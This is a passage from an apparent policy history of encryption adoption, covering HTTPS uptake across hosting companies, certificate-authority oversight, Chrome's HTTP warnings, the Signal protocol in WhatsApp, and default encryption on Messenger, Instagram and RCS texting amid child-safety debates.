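New sites were not clearly more likely to use HTTPS than old ones, so the problem was not going to disappear as old sites shut down. The study estimated a site's age from domain records and, for a random sample of 200 sites, from old copies of the front page, which were used to find when the site had changed hands. How recently the owner had updated a site and which server software it ran were almost no help in predicting whether it used HTTPS, even though EFF's Certbot tool could install a certificate automatically on the two most common kinds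 of server software.

The hosting company mattered far more. The researchers opened accounts at eight of the most popular providers and built websites there to see what an ordinary customer would face.

| Where the site was hosted | Long-tail sites with working HTTPS | What a new customer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 81% | Nothing |
| Amazon | 60% | Varied by service; set up a free certificate on a rented server |
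| Google | 59% | Nothing on some services, a few steps on others |
| Digital Ocean | 51% | Obtain and install a certificate |
| OVH | 49% | Nothing |
| Hetzner | 43% | Request a free certificate |
| The owner's own servers | 25% | Everything |
| GoDaddy | 24% | Usually pay extra |

Customers of all these companies faced the same browser warnings and search ranking rules, and Let's Encrypt's free certificates were open to everyone. So browser pressure and the market price of a certificate cannot explain why Cloudflare's figure was more than three times GoDaddy's. The obvious candidate is the hosting company's own policy, meaning what it charged for HTTPS and whether it switched HTTPS on for its customers.

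Default settings aren't the only possible explanation for the differences between hosting companies. People choose their host, and those who sign up with Cloudflare may care more about security to begin with. Defaults also don't easily explain why OVH, which turned HTTPS on automatically, did no better than Digital Ocean, where customers had to set it up themselves. The reason may be that OVH's automatic setup applied only to new sites. A study that followed the same sites before and after their host changed its default would separate these explanations better than a single scan can.

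There is better evidence that small sites cared about cost. When long-tail sites changed certificate authority, 29% of them went to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8% of top sites. Long-tail sites were also less likely to buy the expensive certificates that require an authority to check a company's legal identity. But these figures cover only sites that already had HTTPS, so they show that owners prefer not to pay without showing that the fee had kept other sites from adopting it.

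Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the 20 largest hosting companies in the long tail moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption there would reach 69%. Persuading 20 companies is much easier than persuading hundreds of thousands of site owners. A year earlier, Felt and colleagues had similarly predicted that the long tail would need five more years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough.

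Large sites probably adopted HTTPS in response to pressure and new features, while small sites probably got it because their hosts could now provide it at almost no cost. The browsers' pressure also depended on cheap certificates. If a browser had put warnings on most of the web in 2014, its users would have learned to ignore them, and site owners could fairly have complained about the cost of complying.

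### How browsers disciplined the certificate authorities

The spread of HTTPS did not make certificates more trustworthy. A browser accepts a certificate for any domain from any authority it trusts, so one careless authority puts every site at risk, however careful the site's owner is. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt.

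Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to these logs, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to a log, whose operator returns a signed promise to include it. The authority passes this promise on with the final certificate. Domain owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Logging makes a false certificate very hard to hide, although it does not stop an authority from issuing one.

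Authorities had little reason to expose their mistakes until Chrome began requiring the signed promises, first for certain expensive certificates in 2015 and then for all new certificates from the end of April 2018.

The logs soon helped to push one of the largest certificate authorities out of the business. In 2015 a certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued without Google's permission appeared in the logs, and in 2017 an outside researcher used them to find more improper certificates. Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting all the certificates Symantec had issued, and finished doing so in October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

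The effect is visible among the 141,000 domains that Aas and colleagues followed. In January 2018, 17,215 of them had certificates under the names Symantec, GeoTrust or Thawte, all Symantec brands. A year later only 561 did, a drop of 97%. The number of domains without HTTPS fell by 32% over the same year. Replacing a certificate is easier than moving a whole site to HTTPS, but Chrome also blocked visitors to sites with Symantec certificates, whereas it only labelled HTTP sites.

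Browser makers have also shortened the life of certificates, so that a stolen key or an outdated check does harm for less time. In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum from about two years to one. Apple imposed the limit anyway in 2020 by announcing that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer. In April 2025 the authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum further, to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt had already encouraged automated renewal with its 90-day certificates, and the 47-day limit makes it close to compulsory, because sites would otherwise have to renew by hand about eight times a year.

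The latest demand came on 3 December 2026, when Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. The change is part of a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that depend on such a key have a little over three months to get a new certificate before Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

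### Chrome asks before opening HTTP sites, 2026

Progress largely stopped after about 2020. Thompson and colleagues explain that most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as the page for setting up a home router. A certificate authority cannot issue a trusted certificate for 192.168.0.1, because millions of networks use that address and nobody owns it. Excluding private sites, HTTPS's share in 2025 was about 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

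The last few per cent of page loads that still use HTTP remain a risk, because an attacker needs only one to send a victim to a dangerous site. Many of these loads are invisible to users because the HTTP address immediately redirects the browser to an HTTPS one, so a "Not secure" label cannot warn them. On ordinary HTTP pages, the label appears only after the browser has already sent data unencrypted.

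In October 2025 Google announced that within a year Chrome would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. Chrome had offered this as an optional setting since 2022. A trial on a small percentage of users found that the median user would see less than one warning a week, and 95% of users would see fewer than three. Google planned to turn the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stronger protection against dangerous sites.

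Chrome made the warning the default for all users on schedule, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October. The warning doesn't cover private addresses, and users can click through it or turn it off. After users approve a site, Chrome doesn't warn them about it again unless they stay away for at least two weeks. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early data nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. Google says no other browser has made this the default.

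Before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Thompson and colleagues report that moving to HTTPS was not especially hard for many of them, but nobody had given it any attention. If so, making certificates cheaper still would not have led these companies to switch, and they did so only because of the deadline.

### Objections to the browsers' power

Dave Winer, a software developer and one of the first bloggers, argued in 2018 that the web does not belong to Google and that Google had no right to set conditions for it. He was especially concerned about old sites, many of which no longer have anyone to maintain them. A warning may drive readers away from these sites' pages, even those that have never required a password.

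Google's defenders can reply that HTTPS protects the reader even on such a page, because anyone on the network route can insert malicious code into an HTTP page. They can add that the warnings came after certificates were free and that readers can still reach the page. This answers the complaint about cost for most sites that are still maintained, but it helps less with abandoned archives, which no one will move to HTTPS.

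The complaint about power is harder to answer. Google runs the most popular browser, the most popular search engine and a huge advertising business, and it used the first two to promote HTTPS. It stood to benefit, because encryption prevents internet providers from inserting their own advertisements into pages or recording what their customers read. Apple lost a vote on certificate lifetimes and overruled the result on its own, while site owners had no vote.

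On the other hand, someone has to discipline the certificate authorities. Site owners cannot do it by switching authorities, since one they have never dealt with can still issue a false certificate for their site. Browser makers can discipline authorities, and in the Symantec case they acted against a large company using evidence that anyone could check in the public logs. No comparable public record constrains a browser maker's decision to put a warning on websites.

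Let's Encrypt has concentrated power too. As an American organisation, it is subject to US sanctions law, and it refuses service to people and organisations on the Treasury's sanctions list. It is also one of the few authorities that issue certificates for Iran's .ir domain, and it issues nearly all of them. Aas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no government had ever forced Let's Encrypt to issue a false certificate.

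Another complaint is that Let's Encrypt gives certificates to scammers. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019. Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but it stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate authority sees a site only when it issues a certificate, while the content can change at any time, and that it can act only against an entire domain. They would leave the checking to browsers and search engines, which can block a single page. This division of labour is reasonable, but it gives browser makers another decision about what people can see.

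## WhatsApp and iMessage: operators switch on end-to-end encryption for everyone

Apple in 2011, and WhatsApp between 2014 and 2016, turned on end-to-end encryption for everyone who used their messaging apps. Users didn't have to set it up, just as a hosting company could move a customer's website to HTTPS without any work by the customer. Email had no equivalent, so for twenty years people who wanted end-to-end encryption had to install it themselves and persuade their correspondents to install it too, and very few did.

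### Why few people encrypted their email

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting email. Each PGP user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, which shows the recipient who wrote it.

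In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether ordinary people could sign and encrypt email. They chose PGP 5.0 because it had an attractive interface and its makers advertised it as suitable for novices. The 12 participants all used email, but none could explain the difference between public-key and private-key encryption. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. They had the manual, and an experimenter played the colleagues and answered their emails.

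To succeed, a participant had to create a key pair, publish the public key, find the public keys of all five colleagues and encrypt the message with them. Only four managed it. Seven people at some point encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. Another created a new key pair for each colleague. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe the encryption had happened automatically. Eight fetched their colleagues' keys from a public server, but only three of them wondered whether the keys were genuine.

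Twelve people are too few to estimate how often such mistakes occur. But the mistakes were basic, and the experimenter prompted people who went wrong, which wouldn't happen in real life. The participants also had a task that required encryption, whereas Whitten and Tygar point out that most people sit down to send email and hope something else is handling security.

Mailvelope, a more modern PGP tool, did not solve the problem. In a later test, nine pairs of participants failed, and only one of those pairs got as far as exchanging keys, according to BuzzFeed News. One participant said they would have "just given up and called" after five minutes.

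PGP also worked only if the recipient used it, and the large email providers never made it part of their standard service. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024), president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, blames the companies' incentives. She contrasts PGP with the encryption that protects online payments, which companies adopted quickly. US export controls on strong encryption had made PGP harder to distribute, but the government largely lifted them in 1999 and the providers still left PGP out. Google, for example, had a direct reason to leave it out, because it scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements until 2017.

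### How the Signal protocol removes the work

The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike launched two apps in 2010, one for encrypted texts and one for encrypted calls, and merged them into Signal in 2014. His small group, Open Whisper Systems, developed the encryption method now called the Signal protocol. Earlier methods for encrypting chats suited conversations where both people were online, because their devices had to exchange keys before the first message. Phones are often switched off or out of range, so the new protocol needed a way to start a conversation while the recipient was offline.

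WhatsApp (2016) set out the steps in a technical paper. Suppose Alice sends Bob a first message:

1. When Bob installs the app, his phone generates a long-term identity key pair, a medium-term pair that it replaces from time to time, and a batch of pairs for one use each. It uploads the public keys to WhatsApp's server and keeps the private ones.
2. Alice's phone asks the server for Bob's public identity key, his medium-term key and one of the single-use keys. The server then deletes its copy of the single-use key.
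3. Alice's phone generates a temporary key pair and combines her keys with Bob's to calculate a shared secret.
4. It encrypts the message with a key derived from that secret and sends it immediately, along with Alice's public identity key and temporary key.
5. When Bob's phone comes online, it calculates the same secret from its own private keys, decrypts the message and deletes the single-use key.

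The third step uses the Diffie–Hellman method, written DH below. Each person combines their own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same number. Someone who has seen only the public keys cannot calculate it. The protocol does this four times and joins the results:

secret = DH(Alice's identity, Bob's medium-term) ‖ DH(Alice's temporary, Bob's identity) ‖ DH(Alice's temporary, Bob's medium-term) ‖ DH(Alice's temporary, Bob's single-use)

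The first two results tie the secret to Alice's and Bob's identities, so an impostor without their private keys cannot produce it. The temporary and single-use keys make the secret different for every new conversation. If Bob's phone has been offline so long that the server has run out of his single-use keys, Alice's phone leaves out the last result.

Each message then gets its own key. The phone holds a "chain key" and puts it through a one-way function twice, once to produce the key for the next message and once to produce the next chain key:

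message key = HMAC(chain key, 1)
next chain key = HMAC(chain key, 2)

A thief who copies the current chain key cannot work out the keys to earlier messages, because nobody can run the function backwards. The thief could still calculate later keys, so whenever the other person replies, the phones perform a fresh Diffie–Hellman calculation and start a new chain. With PGP, by contrast, a stolen private key can decrypt years of old email. Neither system protects messages that remain readable on the stolen phone.

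For a group, each sender creates a chain key and sends it to every member separately over these two-person connections. The sender then encrypts each message once and the server distributes copies, so sending to a large group takes little more work than sending to one person.

The weak point is the server that supplies the keys. If WhatsApp gave Alice a false key for Bob, it could read her messages and pass them on. Alice and Bob can rule this out by scanning a code on each other's phones or comparing a 60-digit number, but the app doesn't require them to. Even a few users who check give the others some protection, because an operator that substituted keys on a large scale would risk discovery.

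| Task | What a PGP 5.0 user had to do | What happens in WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Create keys | Generate a pair and choose a pass phrase | The app does it during installation |
| Publish the public key | Send it to a key server or to each contact | The app uploads it |
| Get the recipient's key | Search a key server or ask for it | The app requests it |
| Encrypt | Select the right keys and press a button | The app encrypts every message |
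| Check that a key is genuine | Judge other people's signatures on it | The user may scan a code or compare 60 digits |
| Prepare for a lost device | Back up the keys | The app makes new keys on the new phone |

WhatsApp encrypts messages automatically, which is how one of Whitten and Tygar's participants had wrongly assumed encryption worked. Marlinspike told Wired in 2016 that the big win comes when "a billion people are using WhatsApp and don't even know it's encrypted", according to TIME's *The Inside Story of How Signal Became the Private Messaging App*.

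### iMessage, 2011

Apple did this before WhatsApp, using a different protocol, when it launched iMessage in October 2011 inside the app that iPhone owners already used for text messages. If the recipient also had an Apple device, the phone sent an end-to-end encrypted message over the internet; otherwise, it sent an ordinary text. Each device generated its own keys, and Apple's servers kept the directory of public keys, so users had nothing to set up.

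Apple's motives are less clear than WhatsApp's. Apple launched iMessage 20 months before the first Snowden story, so the disclosures cannot explain the launch. They did change how Apple talked about the feature, and in June 2013 it stressed publicly that it could not decrypt iMessage conversations. Apple made its money by selling devices, so it lost no advertising revenue by making messages unreadable, and a good messaging service that worked only on Apple devices gave customers a reason to keep buying them. That reason would have applied with or without encryption, so it does less to explain why Apple encrypted iMessage than why Apple built it.

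### WhatsApp, 2013–2016

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded WhatsApp in 2009. The app sent messages without encryption until 2012. Marlinspike proposed end-to-end encryption when he met Acton in late 2013, according to a New Yorker profile quoted in the blog post *Taking Back Our Privacy*. Tom's Hardware's *WhatsApp Co-Founder Joins New 'Signal Foundation,' Invests $50 Million* also puts their meeting in 2013. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014.

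These later accounts do not all agree. TIME, writing in 2020, implies that Marlinspike approached Acton in 2014 and dates their joint work to 2016. But Marlinspike's own announcement from November 2014, *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014), shows that the two teams had already worked together for half a year and that the latest Android version of WhatsApp encrypted text messages by default. Users were exchanging billions of encrypted messages a day, although the encryption did not yet cover group chats, photos or other kinds of phone.

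The order of events affects who deserves the credit. If Marlinspike made his proposal in 2013, WhatsApp's founders learned of the idea before Facebook bought the company. But Facebook owned WhatsApp for most of the rollout and could have stopped the work.

On 5 April 2016 Marlinspike reported in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) that encryption covered every message and call between up-to-date versions of the app, on seven phone platforms. WhatsApp had more than a billion monthly users. AFP's *WhatsApp toughens encryption after Apple-FBI row* (2016) presented the news as a response to the dispute over whether Apple had to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. That dispute became public only in February 2016, when WhatsApp's project was nearly two years old, so it did not prompt the project, though it may have affected how people received the announcement.

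Snowden's disclosures fit the dates better, since they came a few months before Marlinspike met Acton. Whittaker credits them with spreading the use of the Signal protocol. Marlinspike began building encrypted apps in 2010, so the disclosures can't explain why he started, but they may have made WhatsApp's founders more willing to listen to him.

### What the founders said, then and later

WhatsApp's founders gave their reasons in *end-to-end encryption*, published the day they finished the rollout. They wanted to protect users from criminals, hackers, oppressive governments and WhatsApp itself. Koum called the subject personal. He grew up in the Soviet Union, and his family left partly because people there "couldn't speak freely".

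The founders' later actions make WhatsApp's stated reasons for adopting encryption more believable, which matters because companies often give flattering reasons for their decisions. Acton left in September 2017 after a dispute over Facebook's plans for advertising and tracking, and gave up shares worth $850 million. He then put $50 million into a new foundation to support Signal. Koum left in 2018, reportedly also after clashes over strategy. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, thanked Koum for teaching him about encryption, but a farewell message is weak evidence of how the two had argued in private.

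Acton described the business side only after he had left and become a public critic of Facebook. According to Fortune (2019), he told an audience at Stanford that the founders had planned to charge users $1 a year. A billion users would bring in $1 billion, which he thought was enough for WhatsApp but far less than Facebook wanted. WhatsApp's conduct at the time partly supports his account. It charged some users a small annual fee until January 2016, and it carried no advertisements. WhatsApp was not making money from reading messages when the founders chose encryption, so they had no such revenue to lose.

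Facebook had such a business elsewhere. Techzine, drawing on Acton's account, reports that Facebook planned to put targeted advertisements in WhatsApp's Status feature and to sell businesses tools for chatting with customers and analysing the results. Encryption hindered the analysis because Facebook could not read the chats, but Acton said Facebook did not intend to remove the encryption.

Facebook also kept access to some data. The protocol hides what people write, but WhatsApp can still see who writes to whom and when. WhatsApp says it does not normally keep records of this, though it could. In 2016 it changed its terms to require people to share some of their WhatsApp data with Facebook if they wanted to keep using the app. In 2025 WhatsApp introduced ads in Status, outside private chats, so encryption proved compatible with an advertising business, though not the most lucrative kind.

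### Why one company could do it cheaply

WhatsApp used encryption that Open Whisper Systems had already designed and whose code it had published. Much of the money for that work came from the US government. The Open Technology Fund, which Congress finances to counter censorship and surveillance, gave nearly $3 million. Fortune (2016) traces the fund to a policy that Hillary Clinton promoted as secretary of state to help activists abroad communicate in secret. The team was small; Signal reported in 2018 that it had averaged 2.3 full-time software developers over its lifetime and had never employed more than seven people.

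This subsidy made adoption cheaper for everyone, so it cannot explain why WhatsApp acted and others did not. Google's Hangouts and Microsoft's Skype could have used the same published code in 2014, and both companies had far more engineers than WhatsApp.

WhatsApp also controlled both the servers and every copy of the app. It added encryption through ordinary updates and set old versions to expire, so it could eventually block unencrypted messages. During the changeover, once Alice's app detected that Bob's supported encryption, it sent him only encrypted messages. Otherwise an attacker, or WhatsApp's own server, could have made Bob's app look out of date so that Alice's would send messages unencrypted. Nobody has such control over email, which has to work across different companies' systems. Balsa and colleagues warned that the same control lets an operator remove encryption with an update.

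### The arrest in Brazil

Adopting end-to-end encryption also exposed operators to legal action. On 1 March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because WhatsApp had not handed over messages that a judge wanted in a drug-trafficking case. Dzodan did not work for WhatsApp, which had no office in Brazil. He spent a night in jail before another judge ordered his release. WhatsApp said it could not provide the messages because it did not have them.

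Brazilian judges also ordered phone companies to block WhatsApp across the country in December 2015, May 2016 and July 2016. Other judges lifted each block within about a day, partly because it punished millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. AFP noted that people in parts of Latin America, Asia and Africa used WhatsApp in place of the official phone networks. WhatsApp's size therefore gave it some protection, and a small messenger might have stayed blocked.

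WhatsApp completed its rollout five weeks after the arrest. Most of the work was done before the arrest, but Facebook could still have delayed the announcement or exempted Brazil, and it did neither. This is better evidence of commitment than anything the founders wrote, because the company already knew that its employees could go to jail.

### Did users ask for encryption?

People's choice of messenger gives little sign that user demand for encryption drove these decisions. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in the UK about the apps they used and why. Fifty said they mostly used the apps that most of their contacts used. Almost all used WhatsApp, and none used PGP. Some iPhone owners considered iMessage more secure but used WhatsApp even with other iPhone owners, because it also reached everyone else.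 Twenty people thought Telegram was more secure than WhatsApp but used WhatsApp because Telegram did not offer calls at the time.

Most participants could not have chosen an app for its end-to-end encryption, because they did not know what that was. Only three could tell it apart from encryption between the user and the company's server. Fifty-four believed that the company behind an app could read all its messages. Fifty-three thought it best to speak to the other person directly about sensitive matters. Most ranked ordinary text messages as safer than messaging apps, although a phone company can read those texts. Only one participant could explain the purpose of the codes for checking keys.

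The interviews cannot show how common these beliefs are in the population. Forty of the 60 participants were students, and the study deliberately focused on people who did not feel at risk of targeted surveillance. But 51 participants had a degree, so the wider public probably knew less about encryption than they did.

Telegram can read ordinary chats, because it offers end-to-end encryption only in a separate mode called Secret Chat, which did not work for groups. None of the Telegram users in the study used Secret Chat for one-on-one conversations, either because switching was a nuisance or because they forgot. One woman had joined because her father recommended Telegram as protection against eavesdropping by service providers, but her ordinary chats did not have that protection.

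Telegram has grown from 100 million users in 2016 to more than a billion in 2025 without making end-to-end encryption the default. Fortune attributed its early popularity to its emphasis on security. If that is right, people were attracted by its reputation for security and did not check whether it was deserved. Telegram could still have put pressure on WhatsApp, and Fortune remarked that WhatsApp's users now had much less reason to look elsewhere. But WhatsApp could have matched Telegram with an optional secret mode and some advertising, so competition for users does not explain why it encrypted every chat.

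Some people want encryption enough to seek it out. During the protests of 2020, Signal's US downloads between March and August were 50% higher than in the previous six months, according to figures the analysis firm App Annie gave TIME. In Hong Kong, where Beijing was imposing a new security law, downloads rose by 1,000%. Even then, Signal had only tens of millions of users, compared with WhatsApp's two billion. Such demand can sustain a specialist app, but it was too small to make WhatsApp change its service for everyone.

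Users' indifference made the change easier, because WhatsApp had no one to persuade, but it also means that many people don't know when they are protected. A follow-up study, *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018), suggested that the main difficulty may now be helping people who already have an encrypted app to stop sending sensitive information through less secure channels, rather than getting people to adopt one.

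## Messenger, Instagram and text messaging: default against optional encryption, under government pressure

WhatsApp's owners could encrypt every chat within a few years because they controlled every copy of a fairly simple phone app. Facebook Messenger was harder to encrypt because people used it on several devices and in web browsers, and Facebook's servers held years of their chats. The same company offered encryption on Instagram only as an option, and withdrew it in May 2026. No single company controls text messages between iPhones and Android phones, so Apple, Google and the phone carriers had to agree on a method. Meanwhile, governments were arguing over whether companies should encrypt messages by default.

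### Messenger's seven years from option to default

Messenger had an optional encrypted mode from 2016. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that encrypting all private communications end to end was "the right thing to do", according to Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, first planned the change for 2022 at the earliest and then postponed it to 2023, according to the Guardian report quoted in *End-to-End Encryption Will Be on by Default in Facebook Messenger*. The switch to default encryption began on 6 December 2023.

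Meta attributed the delay to safety and engineering. Its head of safety said in 2021 that the company wanted stronger safety features first, and Zuckerberg later testified that safety was "a large part of the reason why it took so long". The engineering problem was that Messenger's servers did many jobs that required reading the messages. For example, when someone shared a YouTube link, the server fetched the title and picture for the preview. With end-to-end encryption, the app had to do this instead.

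Stored chats were harder to encrypt because Messenger users expected to find their old conversations when they logged in on a new laptop. If Meta stores those conversations but cannot read them, the laptop has to get the key from somewhere other than Meta. *The Labyrinth Encrypted Message Storage Protocol* (Meta, 2023) describes the second protocol that the company built to solve this. The user's devices encrypt the history before uploading it, and a device that already has the keys can pass them to a new one. If the user removes a device, the others move to a new "epoch" with fresh keys, so the removed device cannot decrypt later messages. Someone who has lost every device needs a recovery code, a PIN or a key kept in another company's cloud storage.

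Messenger users still had some steps to take when encryption became the default. Popular Science's *Default end-to-end encryption is finally coming to Messenger and Facebook* reported that the rollout to more than a billion people would take months, and that each would get a prompt to set up a recovery method. Encryption for group chats stayed opt-in at first, according to *End-to-End Security for Facebook Messenger*.

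The campaigner Seeley George (2023), in *Meta finally listens to security and rights experts*, described the change as partly a response to a campaign that the group Fight for the Future started after Meta gave police a Nebraska teenager's messages in an abortion case in 2022. Zuckerberg had made his promise in 2019, so the campaign cannot explain the decision, though it may have made a further delay more embarrassing. Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee welcomes Meta end-to-end encryption roll-out for Messenger* (2023) describes another influence, a human rights assessment that Meta had commissioned and that recommended the change.

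### Instagram removes an optional setting

Meta had said that default encryption on Instagram would follow "shortly after" Messenger's, but it never did. Users in some areas could turn encryption on, one chat at a time. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove that option, and it did so on 8 May.

A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that "very few people were opting in" to encryption on Instagram, without giving a figure, and that anyone who wanted it could use WhatsApp. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, replied that a hidden, regional, opt-in feature will have few users whatever people want, so its low uptake is weak evidence about demand. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*, the Global Encryption Coalition argued that low uptake was a reason to make encryption the default.

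Meta was probably truthful about how few people used the feature, and Sifaoui is probably right about why. About 35% of Facebook's users once turned on HTTPS, but they could do so with a single setting for the whole account. Instagram's chat-by-chat option was more like Telegram's Secret Chat, which the Telegram users interviewed by Abu-Salma and colleagues did not bother to use. Low uptake helps explain why Meta could remove the feature so easily, since few people would lose anything.

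Meta faced several other pressures in the same months. A child safety trial in New Mexico had revealed internal documents critical of encryption. From 19 May, the US Take It Down Act required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Sifaoui also notes that Meta can scan direct messages again without encryption, and points to its December 2025 disclosure that people's exchanges with its AI tools in private chats may inform advertising.

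These pressures also applied to Messenger, which has the same owner, faces the same American law and came up in the same trial, yet Meta kept encryption on Messenger. On 11 May, three days after the removal from Instagram, Meta (2026) announced an improved version of Labyrinth that makes encrypted backups more likely to survive a lost phone or a long gap between logins. The most obvious difference is that encryption was the default on Messenger and optional on Instagram. Instagram is also especially popular with teenagers, and Meta may have judged that encrypted chats carried more risk there.

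### Encrypting texts between iPhones and Android phones

A text message, or SMS, passes through the phone company's systems in readable form. Its successor, Rich Communication Services (RCS), travels over the internet and adds features such as better photos and typing indicators, but for most of its history the standard did not include end-to-end encryption. Google added encryption based on the Signal protocol to its Google Messages app, but it worked only when both people used that app. When Apple brought RCS to the iPhone in September 2024, it followed the published standard, so texts between iPhones and Android phones still lacked end-to-end encryption.

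For Alice's iPhone to encrypt a message to Bob's Android phone, both phones must use the same kind of keys. They also need a common way to find each other's keys, confirm which phone number a key belongs to, add and remove group members, and handle a phone that cannot encrypt. WhatsApp could settle all of this with an app update. Apple could have copied Google's method, but would then have depended on a design its main competitor controlled.

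They used Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the internet's standards body published in 2023. MLS is built for groups and arranges the members' devices as the leaves of a tree, with a secret at each fork and the group's key at the top. Each device knows only the secrets on its own path to the top. To change the key, one device creates new secrets along its path and encrypts each one for the devices on the other branch of that fork. In a full tree of 1,024 devices, this takes 10 encrypted secrets, compared with 1,023 if the device sent the new key to every other device separately.

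Most text-message groups are far too small for this to matter much. Apple and Google were probably more attracted to MLS because it was a public standard that neither of them owned. In March 2025 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, added MLS to version 3.0 of its RCS specification, the Universal Profile, and Apple said it would add support.

The two companies launched end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging in beta 14 months later, on 11 May 2026. Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) says that encryption is on by default and will reach new and existing conversations over time, with a lock icon marking the encrypted ones. Both people need current software, and the iPhone user's carrier has to support the feature, so a carrier can keep its customers' texts readable by doing nothing. Weber's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling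 out today* (2026) makes the same announcement for Google.

### What moved Apple to adopt RCS

Apple resisted RCS for years. Google began a public campaign for it in 2022. That year, a journalist complained to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that his mother could not see the videos he sent her, and Cook told him to buy her an iPhone. Competition for phone buyers gave Apple a reason to refuse, because poor texting with Android users made iMessage more valuable. On 16 November 2023, Apple announced that it would adopt RCS.

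The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest technology platforms, is one possible reason Apple adopted RCS. The European Commission opened an inquiry in September 2023 into whether the Act should cover iMessage, and had not finished it when Apple announced RCS support. But the Act would have required Apple to open iMessage itself to rival services, which RCS does not do. Apple also went ahead with RCS, in the United States as well as Europe, after the Commission decided in February 2024 that the Act would not cover iMessage. Regulators may have influenced the timing, but Apple did not need RCS to comply with the Act.

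Pressure from China is a better explanation. The Apple commentator John Gruber argued in 2024 that the Chinese government was the main reason Apple supported RCS, because it had begun drafting a rule requiring new 5G phones to support RCS to be certified. Apple earned nearly a fifth of its 2023 revenue in Greater China, and no other proposed explanation involves a threat to so many sales. The evidence is indirect, since Apple has never confirmed this explanation.

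Carriers had wanted RCS for more than a decade without persuading Apple, so their wishes alone cannot explain the change. They had more influence over when each customer got RCS.

Chinese regulation may have played a role in Apple's adoption of RCS, but it is a poor explanation for the encryption, which the Chinese government has no obvious wish to promote. When Apple announced RCS support, it said it would work with the GSMA to make the standard more secure. Google already encrypted chats between Android phones. Once iPhones could exchange RCS messages with Android phones, the missing encryption was a visible defect in both companies' products, and by then they needed only an agreed standard and a software update to fix it.

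### The child-safety case against default encryption

A provider that can read messages can search them for child abuse. Software reduces each image to a short digital signature and compares it with the signatures of images that child-protection organisations have verified as showing abuse. Other programs look for new abuse images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. The provider reports what it finds to the police or a clearing house, such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the provider's servers cannot run these searches.

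Meta's own analysis projected that default encryption could cut its reports to NCMEC by around 65%, according to press accounts of the New Mexico documents that Sifaoui cites. In 2023, which was mostly over before Messenger's default encryption began, Facebook made 17.8 million reports. WhatsApp, which was already encrypted and had more than two billion users, made 1.4 million. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reported that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, was gravely concerned about the effect on investigations when European rules permitting scanning were about to expire in March 2026.

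The argument is especially strong for Messenger and Instagram, because on a social network an adult can look for children he has never met, study their photos and friends, and then write to them. On WhatsApp he generally needs a phone number. Meta's head of content policy warned internally that Zuckerberg was making "gross misstatements of our ability to conduct safety operations". Default encryption also protects offenders who would not have bothered to install a specialist app. User reports cannot make up for the lost detection, because a groomed child may not recognise the danger and two adults trading abuse images will not report each other.

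Opponents answer that the number of reports is a poor measure of how many children are helped. Facebook found that over 90% of the material it reported in October and November 2020 was the same as or similar to material it had reported before, and that copies of six videos made up more than half. But each new copy can harm the child in it again, and one report among many duplicates may lead police to a child still in danger.

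### The security case for it, and Salt Typhoon

If a provider can read messages, so can anyone who breaks into its systems. In late 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's largest phone companies. The hackers had taken call records in bulk, intercepted some calls and texts of people in government and politics, and reached the systems that the carriers maintained for court-ordered wiretaps.

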